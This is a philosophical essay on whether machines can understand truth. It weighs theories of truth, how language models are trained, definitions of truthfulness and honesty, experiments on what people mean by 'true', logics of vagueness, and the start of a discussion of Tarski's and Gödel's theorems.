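# Can machines understand truth, and can truth-seeking be formalised?

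## What would it take for a machine to understand truth?

Whether a machine can understand truth is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, but most of the material for answering it comes from older theories of what truth is and older theorems about what mathematics can and cannot express. The question now matters in practice because people form beliefs based on what machines produce. Many people ask chatbots everyday questions. Chatbots run on language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further with rewards for good answers. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scientific example, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has made predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction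 of them are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing the system's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

Several writers hold that none of this amounts to seeking truth, and that the search must stay with people. Their reasons differ. Joined into one chain, they come to this:

1. Seeking truth is a human need.
2. An algorithm can carry out only what someone has described mathematically.
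3. The human understanding of truth is ambiguous.
4. Nobody can describe mathematically what is ambiguous in this way.
5. So nobody can transfer truth-seeking to an algorithm.

An algorithm here is any finite, exact procedure that a computer can carry out, including one that the computer has learned from data.

Different writers defend different steps, and not all of them support the conclusion. The Goethe-Institut's *Truth as a Function* supports the first step by arguing that people cannot rely on instinct alone, so they have to tell what is true from what is not to find their way through a complicated world. Landgrebe and Smith defend the mathematical step in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that runs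 on a computer. Their argument is about general intelligence, but if it holds, it would presumably also rule out a machine that understands truth.

The Open University Business School's *How does truth emerge?* supports the third step, drawing on the French existentialist Simone de Beauvoir. On this account, people project meaning from their own viewpoints, so truth is ambiguous, and they disagree because those viewpoints differ, not because they are irrational. This does not rule out a machine understanding truth, but the system would need feedback from many humans on the meanings they see and why those meanings matter to them.

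The fourth step is harder to find stated clearly. An article from the United Nations University comes close. It claims that truth has qualitative aspects that the mean squared error (a standard measure of how far numerical predictions fall from the actual values) cannot capture. But it also treats truth as discrete. In its example, the author either was born in Duthuni Village or was not. A yes-or-no value is easy to express mathematically, so the objection seems to apply to the mean squared error, and programmers can use other measures.

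The Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* states the conclusion in its title. It argues that a system that gives an answer is not seeking truth, whether or not the answer is right, because the search is something people do, both individually and by arguing together. The Institute still sees a use for AI in that search if developers build it to keep disagreements in view rather than hand down doctrine. *Can artificial intelligence stand with truth against falsehood?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, makes a more moral argument that truth takes effort and courage, that no algorithm can replace the effort, and that people who hide behind "AI said it" are shedding a responsibility. This is closer to a claim that people should not transfer the search to machines than a claim that they cannot.

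### Two arguments in one

The Cosmos Institute reaches the conclusion without mentioning mathematics, which shows that steps 2, 3 and 4 yield step 5 on their own. Removing step 1 makes the inference no better or worse. This is the argument from the limits of formalisation. To formalise something is to state it in a language with exact rules, so that one can derive or compute its consequences.

The first step belongs to a second argument, which starts from the human need for truth and is missing a premise. A boiler with a thermostat supplies the warmth people need without needing warmth itself. Similarly, the human need for truth does not by itself prevent machines from finding truth for people. To reach step 5, the argument must add that only a being that needs truth can seek it, because wanting to know is part of seeking.

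The two arguments are independent. If a logician published a complete and exact description of how humans understand truth, step 4 would be refuted, but a program that ran the description would still have nothing at stake in being right, so the argument from need would be unaffected. If engineers built a robot whose survival depended on true beliefs about where the next charging point is, a defender of steps 2 to 4 could still maintain that no program captures what people mean by "true". The arguments also depend on different evidence. A working system could count against the first, but a test score alone can't settle the second, because it concerns what deserves to be called seeking.

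In step 2, "described mathematically" can mean either that the procedure has an exact description or that someone has first described the task. The first reading is true of everything that runs on a computer, including language models. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) says that deep-learning models have "fundamentally straightforward mathematical descriptions". The second reading is false of a great deal of software. AlphaFold's developers, for example, did not write down the rule by which a protein folds; they trained a network on known structures. Steps 3 and 4 are about the task, which is truth as people understand it, so the argument requires the second, less plausible reading. A defender can reply that training only ever finds an imitation of the capability. That may be true, but it is a further claim that needs its own support.

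### Four things that "understanding truth" can mean

On the first cold morning of winter, a thermometer on the bank of a pond reads −4 °C. A calculator converts this to 24.8 °F. A chatbot, told about the cold night, answers, "The pond is frozen." A child believes this until she drops a stone and it goes in with a splash. "I thought it was frozen," she says, "but it wasn't."

The least demanding achievement is to produce true statements. The calculator does this reliably within arithmetic. The thermometer is a borderline case, since it gives a reading but we make the statement. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, illustrates this distinction with a test for lead. The instrument's reading, the calibration log and the database entry all help to make a claim available and open to checking, but perhaps only the clinician asserts that the sample contains lead. The chatbot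 got the pond wrong but gets many other things right. Some philosophers would deny that it produces true statements at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that its words lack literal meaning, though people can still acquire true beliefs from them, much as they do from a thermometer.

Judging whether a given statement is true or false is a different skill. The thermometer cannot do this. The child did it for one sentence, using a stone. A calculator can redo a sum and expose a wrong answer, and a chatbot can sort a list of sentences into true and false with some success.

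A further element is the concept of truth, which is the understanding that a belief or statement can be wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. The child's remark shows this understanding, because she separates what she thought from how the pond was and sees that her thinking made no difference to the ice. The Goethe-Institut, while explaining the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view of truth as a kind of consensus, concedes that we ordinarily want a thing to be true regardless of whether five people believe it or five million. A calculator with a damaged display may show 94.8, which we recognise as a mistake but the calculator does not. The chatbot is harder to judge, because it can print the child's two clauses word for word.

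Last, one can care about truth. The child might have walked out onto that pond, so she minds having been wrong, and next time she will probably throw the stone first.

| | Produces true statements | Tells true from false | Has the concept of truth | Cares about truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Gives readings that people turn into statements | No | No | No |
| Calculator | Yes, in arithmetic | In arithmetic | No | No |
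| Chatbot | Often | Often | Disputed | Disputed |
| Child | Often | Often | Yes | Yes |

These don't have to occur together. AlphaFold does superbly in the first column, but that doesn't imply it has anything in the last two. A swindler does well in the first three, because he has to know what is true in order to steer people away from it, but he fails the fourth. So the claim that machines cannot understand truth is false on one reading and quite plausible on another.

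The arguments also apply to different columns. The argument from formalisation doesn't apply to the first, since a thermometer gets the temperature right without any definition of truth, mathematical or otherwise. It can apply only to the second and third. The argument from need applies to the fourth, and to the others only if one thinks they require caring.

### What was wrong with the child's sentence

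Philosophers disagree about what it means for a sentence such as "The pond is frozen" to be false, and each answer implies a different test of whether a machine understands truth.

On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), in its 2025 revision, describes a modern version in which a fact is an entity built from a thing and a property, and a true proposition has the same parts in the same arrangement. The proposition that the pond is frozen has the parts *pond* and *frozen*. That morning the world contained the pond but not the fact ⟨pond, frozen⟩, so the proposition was false. Some philosophers do without facts and use an approach from the logician Alfred Tarski, in which "the pond" refers to the pond, a thing satisfies "is frozen" if and only if it is frozen, and the truth of the sentence follows from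 these two connections. Hartry Field objected in 1972 that such clauses do not explain what makes a word refer to a thing. This is the main difficulty for machines, because a correspondence theorist will ask what connects the chatbot's word "pond" to any pond, a connection philosophers call grounding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts correspondence for simplicity and judges a model's outputs by whether they match propositions about the world.

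Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, where coherence requires more than freedom from contradiction. "The pond is frozen" fitted with the thermometer reading and the frost on the grass, but it does not fit with the splash, so the system that best accounts for everything leaves it out. The standard difficulty is that the theory is hard to hold without idealism, the view that the world is in some way made up of thought, because it distinguishes so little between a system of beliefs and what the beliefs are about. The theory is more favourable to chatbots than other theories of truth, since a machine that had only ever dealt in text could possess truth in full if its text were coherent enough. Some readers will take this as one more reason to doubt the theory.

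The pragmatists tie truth to inquiry and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* names C. S. Peirce and William James as founders. Peirce held that true beliefs are those that people will accept "at the end of inquiry", while James defined truth in terms of usefulness. "The pond is frozen" fails on both accounts, because anyone who acts on it gets wet, and people would not settle on it however long they investigated that morning's ice. On Susan Haack's reading, the pragmatists keep a kind of correspondence between truth and the world, since scientific inquiry is constrained by something independent of the inquirers. A pragmatist would want to see the machine take part in inquiry by acting on its answers, meeting with surprises, and revising those answers.

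Deflationists think all three theories wrongly assume that truth has a nature for a theory to uncover (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on deflationism, 2021). On their view, to call "The pond is frozen" true is just to say that the pond is frozen. This follows the T-schema, "'S' is true if and only if S". Tarski required any adequate definition of truth to yield an instance of this schema for every sentence of a language, though he also proved that a rich enough language cannot define its own truth. The word "true" is still useful in remarks such as "Everything she told me was true", where the speaker could not repeat each sentence. A chatbot easily meets the deflationist's standard for understanding "true", since it can move between "it is true that the pond is frozen" and "the pond is frozen". It is harder to tell whether the chatbot understands "pond" and "frozen".

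The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists Tarski's semantic theory separately as a fifth theory, first raises the question of what sorts of things can be true. If sentences can be true, a chatbot produces thousands of truths, but if only beliefs can, we can't credit it with any until someone shows that it has beliefs.

### How a language model comes about

The making of a language model has three stages that matter here. Developers begin with an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, which for a text of tokens *w*₁, *w*₂, … is

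−∑ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁).

The penalty is small when the network gave a high probability to the token that came next. If a text reads "In January the pond is frozen" and the network gave "frozen" a probability of 0.8, the penalty for that word is about 0.22 (using natural logarithms). If it gave 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The calculation doesn't check whether the pond is frozen. A network trained on text that contains people's mistakes can therefore reduce its penalty by repeating them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, produced common misconceptions even when prompted to answer accurately, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Newer models are far better than GPT-3, but the objective of this first stage still measures fit to text.

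A sceptic could conclude from this that the system aims at text and not at truth, but Reynolds argues that the facts can still constrain its output indirectly. People wrote much of its training text after looking, measuring and being corrected, and the constraint holds where the effects of that correction survive training. He calls this *derivative answerability*. An output is answerable to its subject to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces or accepts. Derivative answerability gives a text-only chatbot decent odds of being right about what ponds do in January, but no access to this pond this morning.

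In the second stage, developers reward answers. People compare or score what the model writes, often with the help of a second model that has learned to predict their scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what earns the reward. Evans and colleagues warn that rewarding clicks could train a model to produce falsehoods that attract clicks, perhaps without the developers' knowledge; rewarding people's careful judgements of truth should do better. Reynolds expects feedback based on human preferences to improve a model's conversational manner before it improves its factual accuracy. For some tasks, a program can score answers without relying on human preferences, for example by checking a sum or running code against tests.

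The third stage adds tools, such as web search, code execution or a camera, which can bring new facts into the answer. Reynolds calls the result *live answerability*. For example, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable if it comes from a calibrated instrument with logs and later checks, and weakly answerable if a text-only system writes it because such numbers suit the genre. The sentence means the same thing in both cases and may be true in both. He predicts that each tool will help only where it supplies what the task lacked. The pond example slightly supports this, since a live thermometer feed would not have corrected the chatbot (the air really was at −4 °C, yet the water was open), but a camera might have.

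Nobody writes down what truth is at any of these stages. Developers instead use the next token, the rater's score or the result of a test, which they can measure. Defenders of the argument from formalisation can cite this as proof that the machine is optimised for something other than truth, while their opponents can cite it as proof that step 2 requires a description nobody needed.

### Truthfulness, honesty and truth-seeking

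People often praise a system as truthful, honest or truth-seeking as if these were one virtue. Evans and colleagues separate the first two by definition, and add a third property for the beliefs in between:

- A system is *truthful* if, for every statement S, it states S only if S is true.
- It is *honest* if it states S only if it believes S.
- It is *undeluded* if it believes S only if S is true.

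A system that is honest and free from delusion is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone is not enough. The child who said "The pond is frozen" before she dropped the stone believed it, but she was wrong. Her brother also thought the pond was frozen, and when he told her it wasn't so that he could have the ice to himself, he happened to say something true. A system that lies is unlikely to keep saying true things by accident, so Evans and colleagues expect a fully truthful system to be honest almost without exception.

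Evans and colleagues would rather hold AI to a standard of truthfulness than one of honesty. Truthfulness can be checked by comparing a statement with the world, whereas checking honesty requires finding out what the system believes, if it believes anything. Also, if the only rule is to say what one believes and a falsehood earns a reward, training may produce a system that believes the falsehood. But no judge knows all the truths, so they propose a narrower working standard, that a system should avoid *negligent falsehoods*. These are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this.

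A system that believes nothing and says nothing meets all three definitions perfectly. Evans and colleagues recognise this, so they also want a truthful system to be informative. Ideally, it would make a statement in reply to a suitable question if and only if the statement was true. Even a system that met this ideal need not be seeking truth. Truth-seeking is the process of gathering and weighing evidence to replace ignorance or error with true belief. The child had just said something false, but she was seeking truth when she let go of the stone.

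What truth-seeking consists of is open to dispute. The Cosmos Institute lists several candidates, including bringing thought into line with reality, finding out what works in the long run, and building webs of beliefs that support each other. These are the older theories of truth recast as activities. It favours an answer from John Stuart Mill, who traced what is respectable in the human mind to the fact that "his errors are corrigible", by discussion as well as experience. Reynolds describes something similar that does not require a human being. An arrangement of model, tools and checkers has *corrective control* when it can detect and repair a new error through live and sufficiently independent routes. A chatbot with a camera over the pond could have this, since it could answer, look, and withdraw the answer. Whether it would then be seeking the truth depends on how we read "in order to"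 in the definition. It would be if the phrase describes what the procedure is set up to achieve, but if the phrase means that someone has to want to know, the camera does not help to meet that requirement.

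## Is the human idea of truth too ambiguous to describe mathematically?

The argument from the limits of formalisation is that the human understanding of truth is too ambiguous to describe mathematically. But "ambiguous" can mean at least four different things, and mathematics can describe some of them much better than others.

A word may have several meanings. "True" means loyal in "a true friend" and factual in "a true story". Someone who confuses the two needs to have the meanings explained, because more evidence would not clear up the confusion.

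A word can also be vague, which in philosophy means that it has borderline cases. Someone who knows that ice covers exactly 70% of a pond can still be unsure whether "The pond is frozen" is true, because "frozen" has no sharp boundary.

Sometimes whether people accept a sentence as true depends on the context. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin discussed the sentence "France is hexagonal". He thought it might be good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and concluded that it is a rough description rather than a true or false one. The general and the geographer can agree about every kilometre of the border and still disagree about whether the sentence is accurate enough.

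People can also disagree about the standard for truth. The University of Amsterdam's *Youniversalism measures growing reliance on personal truth* (2026) describes a scale that measures how far people treat their own feelings as the source of truth. Bastiaan Rutjens, one of its developers, expects people who strongly hold this view to be harder to convince with data or experts. Such a person may disagree with an epidemiologist about what would show a sentence to be true, even if both understand the sentence in the same way.

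### What people mean by "true"

In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss ran long interviews with 300 people who were not professional philosophers. The interviewers, who were new to the subject so that they would not steer the answers, asked for examples of truths, whether everything true has a common characteristic, and whether truth is absolute. Næss found every theory that philosophers had discussed in the replies, but no theory had a majority. He concluded that it is nonsense to speak of *the* common-sense view of truth.

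In *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth*, Asay accepts that there was no majority theory but doubts that the interviews revealed different meanings. He separates the concept of truth, which lets people think about truth, from a person's conception of it, which is their set of beliefs about it. Two people with rival conceptions can share the concept. If they didn't, philosophers with competing theories of truth would have spent the last century discussing different things. On this reading, Næss found a lot of disagreement about truth but no proof that "true" is ambiguous. Reuter and Brun (2022), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, add that people use many concepts competently but describe them badly, so they may make up answers to such abstract questions on the spot.

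More recent researchers therefore gave people particular statements to think about. Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski (2013) showed some participants the sum 30 + 55 = 85 and others a claim that a house is blue. They then asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that a claim is true if it reports how the world is. Agreement averaged 3.63 among those shown the claim about the house and 2.81 among those shown the sum. Participants thus seemed more inclined to see truth as correspondence with the world when thinking about a house than when thinking about arithmetic, a distinction many philosophers would also make.

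Reuter and Brun looked for variation within everyday factual talk. In one story, Robert says that Jill is at a party, relying on what she told him, but she has changed her plans. In the other, Maria says that she has a certain Rolex in her safe, not knowing that a burglar has taken it. Each of 91 participants read one story and judged whether the character's statement was true or false. Neither statement matched the facts, but 59.6% of those who read about Robert called his true, and 56.8% of those who read about Maria called hers true.

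The researchers then reversed the stories. Robert forgets that Jill said she would stay away, says she is at the party, and turns out to be right. Maria forgets that she bought the Rolex and says, correctly, that it isn't in the safe. This time 65.2% called Robert's answer true, but only 35.4% said the same of Maria's.

One objection is that participants were judging whether Maria was honest. To test this, Reuter and Brun returned to the first Rolex story and first asked some participants whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge. All of them said yes, and 51.1% then called her answer true, compared with 71.1% of those who weren't asked the extra question. The drop was only marginally significant, but it suggests that honesty explains some but not all of the answers. Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" is ambiguous and can mean either that a statement matches the facts or that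 it fits the speaker's other beliefs.

That left open whether individuals switch between two senses of "true" or different people use different senses. In *The Ambiguity of ‘True’ in English, German, and Chinese*, Reuter gave each participant two stories with the same structure. In one, Maria repeats what Tom told her about going to a party. In the other, Jennifer repeats an incorrect formula for sugar that she learned from her father.

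| Language | Called the party answer true | Called the sugar answer true | Called the party answer true and the sugar answer false |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.8% | 12.7% | 36.7% |
| German | 51.3% | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Mandarin | 72.2% | 30.4% | 46.8% |

With a second pair of English stories included, 58 of 159 English speakers switched. Reuter suggests that the stakes, the informant's reliability and the subject matter may each affect which sense people choose. His Mandarin speakers all lived outside China, so the third row is weak evidence about people in China. Wyatt and Ulatowski complain more generally in *Looking across languages* that philosophers have built universal theories of truth on intuitions about English words.

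In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter report a later experiment in which people's judgements of truth depended heavily on how the question was worded. They compared six ways of asking about the same kind of statement. When the question mentioned the speaker, as in "Is Maria's answer true?", around half the participants said yes, but when it asked only about the content, as in "Is it true that Tom is at the party?", almost everyone said no. Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. Mentioning the speaker may bring out a second sense of "true", or the word may have a hidden setting for whose perspective counts. People may also interpret the word relative to the speaker's perspective on the spot, or unconsciously answer a different question, whether the speaker is being truthful.

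Whichever is right, people nearly all agree about the plain question, the one someone asks when she wants to know whether the pond is frozen. The disagreement appears under conditions that the experimenters could name in advance, so it is much more limited than the ambiguity on which the argument depends.

Researchers have made some progress in describing individual people's concepts of truth mathematically. Huber, Künstle and Reuter, in *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*, asked people to list features of truth, and about 70% named honesty while only about 40% mentioned anything like fact or reality. They then had 194 other participants judge which of two words was more similar to a third, using "truth" and six related words. An algorithm turned each person's judgements into a map on which similar words lie close together. The maps tended to be closest to that of an imaginary correspondence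 theorist, and they predicted individual verdicts on a story with about 70% accuracy. Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True* (2026) reports similar work in the journal *Cognition*, in which 55% of 200 participants came out closest to correspondence. These maps cover only seven words and describe how a person relates truth to other ideas rather than what truth is, but the researchers were able to measure the ambiguity without first resolving it.

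### Several ways of being true

Pluralists about truth hold that statements can be true in more than one way, usually depending on their subject. "Water is H₂O" may be true because it matches the world, and "Manslaughter is a felony" because it fits a body of law. The University of Connecticut's *Speaking Truth* gives a political reason to look beyond the correspondence theory: the theory's failure to explain moral and political truth can make people cynical about whether there is any.

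Crispin Wright, in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), starts from platitudes about truth, such as that to assert something is to present it as true, and that a belief can be justified without being true. He argues that any property that satisfies the platitudes in some area of talk can serve as truth there. This property may be correspondence to the facts when we talk about ponds, and what Wright calls superassertibility when we talk about whether a joke is funny. A statement is superassertible if there is a justification for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any new information.

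This raises a difficulty about reasoning across subjects. Christine Tappolet's example is that if wet cats are funny and this cat is wet, then this cat is funny. A valid argument is supposed to preserve truth from its premises to its conclusion, but if the premises are true in different ways, it is hard to say what the argument preserves. Michael Lynch answers in *Truth as One and Many* (2009) that truth is a single property with a certain role, and that different properties manifest it in different domains. On this view, the argument about the cat preserves that single property.

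I think pluralism counts against the claim that truth is too ambiguous to formalise. Mathematicians define a group by listing axioms, which rotations and whole numbers can satisfy in different ways. Wright's platitudes work rather like such a list. A pluralist program would still have to identify a statement's domain, and the experiments suggest that broad domains won't be enough, since a guest's whereabouts and the formula for sugar are both empirical matters.

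### From "ambiguous" to "impossible to describe"

Ambiguity is easiest to formalise when a word has several distinct meanings, because a logician can give each meaning its own symbol. Reuter and Brun point out that the two senses of truth they found have different structures. Correspondence to the facts is a property of one statement, while coherence is a relation between a statement and a set of beliefs, and it comes in degrees. Maria's claim about her Rolex is highly coherent but doesn't correspond to the facts, which is not a contradiction.

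Vagueness takes more work to formalise. Suppose sensible speakers could draw the line for "frozen" anywhere from 50% to 95% ice cover. Under supervaluation, which Kit Fine developed for vague language in 1975, a statement is true if it holds wherever in that range we draw the line, false if it fails wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. At 70% cover, "The pond is frozen" is neither true nor false, but "The pond is frozen or it isn't" is true because it holds wherever we draw the line.

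The drawback is that an "either–or" statement can be true when neither half is. It is also true that some exact percentage separates frozen ponds from the rest, although this is not true of any particular percentage. The ends of the range are vague too, since nobody can say why it should start at 50% rather than 49%.

Fuzzy logic instead gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In a common version, "not *p*" has the value 1 minus the value of *p*, and "*p* and *q*" has the lower of the two values. Suppose a pond is frozen to degree 0.5, and a nearby ditch, with slightly more ice, is frozen to degree 0.6. Then "the pond is frozen and the ditch is not" has the value min(0.5, 0.4) = 0.4, but it should be plainly false, because the ditch has more ice. Supervaluation does make it false, since wherever the line for "frozen" is drawn, the ditch counts as frozen if the pond does. Defenders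 of fuzzy logic must also explain why the pond's degree is 0.5 and not 0.51.

It isn't clear how much of this concerns "true" itself. If "The pond is frozen" is a borderline case, then so is "It is true that the pond is frozen", but the vagueness comes from "frozen". Reuter and Brun suggest that vagueness played little part in the stories in their first study, because only eight of the 91 participants chose "not sure".

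Logicians can make truth relative to a standard. For example, we can fit the closest hexagon to France's outline and measure the error as a percentage of the country's area. "France is hexagonal" is then true relative to a tolerance if the error is below it. A general might allow 15% and a geographer 1%.

A single tolerance does not always work. Boston College describes a case from psychological research in which someone knows that 114 people attended an event, but one source reports 109 and another reports 100. People are likely to accept 100 as true because they take it for an estimate, even though 109 is closer. We can write a rule for this too, under which a stated number is true if it equals the real number rounded to the precision the speaker intended. Rounded to the nearest hundred, 114 becomes 100, so the estimate is true. The figure of 109 is false because it is given to the nearest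 person, and 114 people attended.

The rule works once it has the intended precision, but the words "100 people attended" don't specify it, so a listener has to infer it from the situation. *Intuitive Theories of Truth* (Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people knew exactly how accurate statements were, yet reached opposite verdicts on them depending on whether the source meant to inform or deceive. A full description of how people use "true" may therefore also need the speaker's intentions as an input.

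People also disagree about which standard of truth should guide belief. A logician can define "true by the evidence" and "true by my feelings" and compute with both, but no definition answers that question. I doubt that this disagreement counts as ambiguity, and people have not settled it among themselves either.

So ambiguity alone does not put something beyond mathematics. But in each case the logic needs an input it does not provide, such as the sense of the word, the range of acceptable lines or the intended precision. A defender of the argument can say that human understanding of truth consists largely of supplying these inputs.

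### Replacing the everyday concept

Rudolf Carnap thought a formal concept did not have to reproduce an everyday one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one for some purpose. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to do its job, as well as exact, fruitful and reasonably simple. Physicists replaced "warm" with temperature in this way. A council deciding when to allow skating on a pond could replace "frozen" with "covered everywhere by at least 10 cm of ice".

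Reuter and Brun want to do something similar for "true" in public debate. They prefer separate concepts for correspondence and coherence. They reject a combined concept because nobody could say how to weigh the two, and an overall score would hide the confusion they want to remove. They also advise people to avoid the word "true" where it might mislead. For example, we could say that Maria's answer fitted what she knew but that the watch was not in the safe. Alfred Tarski, who also thought the everyday word covered several concepts, had given similar advice.

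P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept can change the subject and leave the original puzzle unsolved. Truth may be an especially bad candidate for replacement. *Truth at the Limits of Conceptual Engineering* (Miyata-Sturm, 2023) discusses two arguments that nobody can re-engineer the concept, both based on a thought experiment by Matti Eklund. The idea is tempting because anyone who recommends a new concept of truth presumably thinks it is true, in the old sense, that the new one is better.

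Carnap's reply seems sufficient to me for a limited task such as checking dates in an encyclopaedia. It seems less adequate for truth-seeking as a whole, because someone still has to decide the purpose and notice when the replacement stops serving it.

### Learning a concept from examples

Logic and explication both start with a person writing down a definition, but machine learning doesn't have to. Engineers can train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to recognise frozen ponds without anyone defining "frozen". They collect photographs and ask people to label each one "frozen" or "not frozen". A network gives each photograph a number *p* between 0 and 1, and training reduces a penalty much like a language model's, here −log *p* if the label is "frozen" and −log(1 − *p*) if it isn't.

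The network can even learn where people disagree. If ten people label the same photograph and six choose "frozen", the average penalty is

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6.

The trained network is a very long formula that approximates how these people use the word, including its ambiguity. No one could write it down and understand it as a definition, but an algorithm doesn't need such a definition, just as AlphaFold doesn't need one to predict how proteins fold.

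The same could hold for "true". Oktar and colleagues think it unlikely that language models judge truth by the same mechanisms as people, but plausible that training teaches them to mimic people's intuitive theories of truth, including social norms about how much evidence is enough. (Researchers also use probes to test whether a model's internal activations separate true statements from false ones, but that is a different question from whether the model uses the word as people do.)

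Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth Machines*, object to what counts as truth in this kind of training. Engineers call the reference labels "ground truth", as if they were facts, but people decide how to frame the problem, what data to use and what an ideal answer looks like. InstructGPT, a close relative of the first ChatGPT, learned from the judgements of 40 English-speaking workers. OpenAI asked the workers to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and its developers admitted that the workers disagreed significantly. Munn and colleagues argue that people with very different upbringings and educations will naturally disagree about the best answer, and that the finished model blends their conflicting views into confident statements.

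The pond classifier shows how blending labels can lose information. If six labellers call the pond frozen and four don't, the network learns 0.6 whatever the reason for the split. The six may have thought the patch of open water was small enough to ignore while the four didn't, which would make the photograph a borderline case. Or the six may have gone by the look of the ice while the four would call a pond frozen only if it could bear a person's weight, in which case they were using different standards.

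I think this is a good objection to calling the labels "truth", but it doesn't show that a machine cannot acquire the concept. Munn and colleagues say that a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500 would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Nearly all the people who wrote those texts put it there too, and they had the human understanding of truth. Children also learn the word "true" from people with particular views. But children can check what they hear, for example by dropping a stone on the ice, while a classifier that has only its labels cannot. That is a reason to give machines ways of checking, which some now have.

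### Judging what matters

Munn and colleagues also mention AI models that failed in real hospitals because their ground truth left out the know-how that doctors gain over years of practice. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such know-how tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that we know more than we can tell; for example, we can pick out a familiar face from a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that science depends on tacit knowledge because scientists have no rule for deciding which problem is promising or which odd result to ignore.

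Hans-Georg Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1960) makes a related argument about texts, history and law. A judge works out what a statute means partly by asking what it requires in the case before her, rather than understanding it completely before applying it. She brings assumptions from her own time and tradition. The text may lead her to revise some of them, but no method can determine in advance which ones.

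Hubert Dreyfus used related ideas to argue against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Many programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts. But any real situation contains endlessly many facts, so a program has to select the relevant ones. A rule for selecting them would need another rule for when to apply it, and so on. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and practical skills already make some things stand out as important.

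This makes the argument from formalisation much stronger than a general complaint about ambiguity. Logic can handle "100 people attended" once someone has specified how precise the number is meant to be. That requires judging what matters to these people on this occasion, and if Polanyi, Gadamer and Dreyfus are right, the judgement doesn't follow explicit rules. An algorithm consists of explicit rules, so according to this argument, no algorithm can make the judgement.

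The last inference is weak because a skill can lack explicit rules and still be computable. Polanyi's own example of cycling shows this. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he explains that a cyclist keeps her balance by steering into a fall, along a path whose curvature, for a given angle of imbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. His point was that cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and that knowing it would not teach anyone to ride. But the rule is a formula, and a machine can use it. A property can also be exactly defined and still not be computable. "This program will eventually stop" has an exact definition, but it follows from Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is true.

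Dreyfus's regress, similarly, threatens a program that has to look up a rule before deciding what is relevant. Training a network already makes some features of the input count for more than others, so the network doesn't need to look up a rule. Dreyfus recognised this, and in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he argued instead that a network might generalise from its examples in ways that no person would, unless it shared our needs and way of life. If every frozen pond in the photographs lay under a grey sky, the classifier might learn to identify frozen ponds by the sky. This is a serious worry, but engineers can test for it with a photograph of a frozen pond in sunshine.

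The reply shows only that the absence of explicit rules does not prove that judgement is uncomputable. It does not show that an algorithm for judgement exists, and Landgrebe and Smith would deny that one does, on the separate ground that nobody can model the brain well enough.

Gadamer's judge is also a harder case than Polanyi's cyclist. A cyclist who steers badly falls off, so training can aim at staying upright. When a judge applies an old statute to a new kind of case, her decision partly settles what the statute will mean from then on. A program might predict every decision she makes, but its predictions would not settle the statute's meaning unless people agreed to treat them as rulings, and accuracy would not oblige people to agree.

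## Do the theorems of Tarski and Gödel put truth beyond machines?

A defender of the argument from formalisation can use two theorems to claim that mathematics cannot capture truth even where nothing is ambiguous. Both theorems concern arithmetic, where an exact account of truth should be possible if it is possible anywhere. A sentence such as "7 is a prime number" has no borderline cases, and people with different purposes would agree about it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that no consistent set of exact rules can prove every truth of arithmetic, and in 1933 Alfred Tarski published a proof that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic.

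### Tarski's proof

The language of arithmetic can express statements about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, using addition, multiplication, equality, "not", "and", and phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". One of its true sentences is "There is a number *x* such that *x* + *x* = 6". The language has no words for sentences, so the proof starts by assigning each sentence a number to represent it.

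Computers store text as numbers. In ASCII, the characters of "2+2=4" have the numbers 50, 43, 50, 61 and 52. If we write each with three digits and run them together, we get 50,043,050,061,052, which we can use as the sentence's code number. Any other fixed scheme would work, as long as we can recover the sentence from the number. Mechanical operations on sentences, such as replacing one symbol with another, then become calculations with numbers, and Gödel showed that the language of arithmetic can describe all such calculations.

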